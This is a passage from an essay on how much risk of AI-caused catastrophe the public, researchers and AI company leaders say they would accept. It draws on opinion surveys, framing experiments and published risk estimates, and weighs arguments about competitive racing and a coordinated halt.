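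Questions about bans give a rough idea of how many people want no risk at all. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely US voters in June. Given a choice between mandatory standards for the most advanced AI and a ban on more powerful systems, 66% chose standards and 21% chose the ban, though many who chose standards may have assumed that these would make further development safe. When the alternative to a ban was no regulation, 63% chose the ban. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits. But that question was about AI in general, so people could have disagreed because they liked everyday tools such as translation apps.

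Americans are much more hostile to superintelligence. The blog post *my hobby running deranged surveys* reports small online polls of 200 to 500 people each. Only 6% thought building superintelligent AI was a good idea, and 75% thought it was a bad one. When the question was about AI that repeatedly improves itself, which many researchers expect to lead to superintelligence, support doubled to 12%, so small differences in wording or sample can evidently change the results.

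In the same polls, only 51% of respondents favored a world without scarcity, and someone who doesn't want abundance has no reason to accept a risk to get it. One reader of the post also suggested that many people say no to any hypothetical they consider impossible. For example, they say they don't want to live forever because they think nothing can live forever. In a survey about Faust parameters, these people would appear to accept no risk, even though they had never considered the trade.

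### How bad people think extinction is

A person's tolerance also depends on how much worse they think extinction is than other disasters. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested this judgment with a version of Parfit's comparison. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The researchers counted people who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

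Only 23% did so in a British sample. The researchers then varied the story for other participants. In one version the victims were zebras, and in another the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them. In a third, the researchers reminded participants that survivors could rebuild and have a long future. In the last, participants read that humanity, if it survived, would eventually live for a very long time without war, crime or depression.

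| Version of the story | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | Not asked |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | Not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | Not asked |
| Utopia if humanity survives | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Schubert and colleagues ran the American and student versions themselves to check the British result. They found most of the same pattern, but the effect of sterilization in the American sample was too small to rule out chance. They concluded that people think mainly about the immediate deaths and tend to overlook the lost future unless something draws their attention to it.

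Nobody in these experiments had to accept a risk, but the results suggest that answers to a Faust question would be easy to change. People who think only of the immediate deaths would presumably accept more risk than people who also count the lost future. A short reminder of the long term more than doubled the share of British participants who found extinction uniquely bad, so a similar reminder in a Faust survey would probably lower the risk people say they would accept.

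Promising a wonderful future could either raise or lower the risk people say they would accept. In the experiment, utopia follows as long as humanity survives, so a person who expects it has more to lose by gambling. In Aaronson's bargain, the benefit comes only from the gamble. On the earlier scale, where the present course is worth 100 and the answers add 2, the break-even probability of catastrophe is 2%. If people expect a much better future without the gamble, so that the present course is worth 200, the break-even probability falls to 1%. A survey would need to tell respondents what happens if they refuse the gamble.

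In a separate sample of 183 Americans who had to answer yes or no, 78% said that human extinction would be bad. The other 22% might name a very high Faust parameter because they don't much mind the catastrophe.

### From a patient's life to everyone's

Health researchers have much more experience asking people what risk of death they would accept. The average answer in Robinson and colleagues' seizure study implied accepting about an even chance of death for a cure, about fifty times the risk that half of the Australians refused. But the British respondents in that study were imagining life with a brain tumor, which most people would badly want to escape, whereas many of the Australians presumably found the present they would be risking tolerable.

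Wording strongly affects such choices. In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked patients, doctors and students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery carried an immediate risk of death but offered better odds of long-term survival. When the researchers gave the figures as chances of surviving, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% when they gave the same figures as chances of dying. Respondents to a Faust survey might therefore accept a risk more readily if it were described as a 99% chance of survival rather than a 1% chance of extinction.

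People also tend to give small probabilities too much weight. In 1992 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated from people's choices between monetary gambles that a typical person treats a 1% chance of losing as if it were about 4%. If people did the same with extinction, someone who refused any risk above 1% might accept about 4% after weighing the odds accurately. But extinction is very different from losing money, and some of this caution may be a considered preference rather than a mistake.

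Faust surveys probably share the framing problems of health surveys, but the levels of risk people accept in health surveys don't apply to Faust surveys. Bypass surgery kills roughly one patient in fifty, and many people with heart disease accept that risk for themselves. Bostrom's surgery analogy involves a single patient, but humanity consists of eight billion people with different risk tolerances. Cooper and colleagues found that most people became more cautious when they chose for a whole population. A patient who dies in surgery also leaves behind a family, a country and a species, and some people take comfort in that when they accept a risk to themselves.

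The source of a risk may also affect whether people accept it. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) reviews an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which people wanted AI drivers to be substantially safer than human ones. Other researchers have attributed such demands partly to the greater outrage people feel when a machine causes harm. People might therefore refuse a risk from AI that they would accept from a vaccine with the same odds and benefit.

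### People who have named a number

The few individuals who have named a limit were considering very different benefits. Compton reportedly would accept a risk of three in a million to build an atomic bomb, and Aaronson would accept 2% to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Sam Bankman-Fried agreed to a 49% risk in a hypothetical game that might create a second Earth.

The reader of Häggström's blog who would accept a 1% risk, and seriously consider 20%, had in mind a benefit of good thousand-year lives for everyone. He also saw a very high risk that, without superintelligence, humanity would die out within 1,000 years or end up in a dictatorship. Part of the 20% was therefore risk he would take to escape other dangers, and he might accept much less if he thought the present course was safe. He wanted somebody to study what risk the public would accept, and warned Häggström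 not to take the result for granted.

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has come close to stating how much risk he would accept. In March 2024 he put the chance that AI would end humanity at about 10% or 20%, but said that the likely good outcome outweighed the bad one. If he meant both statements literally, he would accept a risk of at least 10% for the benefits he expects. At the launch of a new xAI model in July 2025, he said he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that AI would turn out badly, because he would at least like to be alive to see it. This resembles Aaronson's curiosity, though Musk wanted to watch what happened rather than learn the answers to particular questions.

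### The risk that developers see

Most AI leaders and researchers have said how likely they think a disaster is, but not how much risk they would accept. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% (mean 16.2%) that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event on the subject nearly the same question, and the median answer was between 40% and 60%. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most people.

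*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects statements by the heads of AI companies. In 2023 Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance of a civilization-wide catastrophe at 10–25%. Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in 2015, some months before he helped found OpenAI. Elon Musk called AI a fundamental risk to civilization in 2017, six years before he founded xAI. Neither Altman's statement nor Musk's included a probability.

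More such estimates appeared in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company and stayed, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). Other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI discussed whether their estimates were under 10%, over 10% or over 50%. A columnist at Talking Points Memo compared this to a late-night talk in a college dormitory and thought nobody had a framework for assigning such probabilities. He added that many critics on the left dismissed the warnings as an attempt to scare people, and thought they might be partly right.

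If the estimates aren't meant seriously, they are weak evidence of what risk these people accept. Even sincere estimates vary enormously. Growiec and Prettner observe that Altman, Amodei and Musk continue to develop AI at full speed despite having mentioned rather high risks. In the same paper, they associate the AI researcher Yann LeCun with a scenario in which the risk is below 0.01%. Someone who believes the risk is that low could build AI with a Faust parameter of one in 10,000.

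### What continued work reveals

A developer who keeps building accepts only the change her company makes to the total risk, so continuing when she sees a 25% risk doesn't show that she would accept 25%. Suppose she thinks the risk is 25% if her company continues and 24.9% if it closes. By continuing, she accepts an added risk of 0.1 percentage points. If she instead thinks the risk would be 26% without her company, she could continue with a Faust parameter of zero.

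Developers have long argued that others would build AI anyway. In a May 2015 email to Musk, later disclosed in a lawsuit between them, Altman wrote that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. Anthropic similarly defends its own existence by arguing that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who care about safety should be among the leaders. A leading company can study the most capable models, show that safety measures are practical and influence regulation. A safety researcher can make a more modest version of this argument for staying at a company, since resigning may leave it moving just as fast and a little less carefully.

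Critics reply that such beliefs are convenient for people who profit from them. Each company may think it is more careful than its rivals, but they can't all be right. One of the studies of self-driving cars found that most drivers also rate themselves above average. A new competitor can also make everyone else hurry, even if its own models are safe. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI companies and some safety organizations have promoted risk tolerances distorted by a supposed arms race, and that the public should decide how much harm is acceptable. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who put the chance of catastrophe at 20% in 2023, urged safety-minded employees to quit.

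Individual contributions to a risk can also be small even when the collective contribution is large. If five companies each correctly believe that closing alone would reduce the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, none accepts much risk by continuing. But if all five closed together, the risk might fall from 25% to almost nothing.

A leader's response to a proposal for everyone to stop would therefore reveal more about their risk tolerance than their decision to keep building. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* calls for a halt that covers all relevant companies and governments. A leader who believed that such a halt would work and remove most of a 25% risk could no longer say that others would build the technology anyway. If they still opposed the halt, that would be fairly good evidence of a high tolerance. But a leader with a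 low tolerance could also oppose it if they expected rivals to cheat or thought that enforcing it could start a war.
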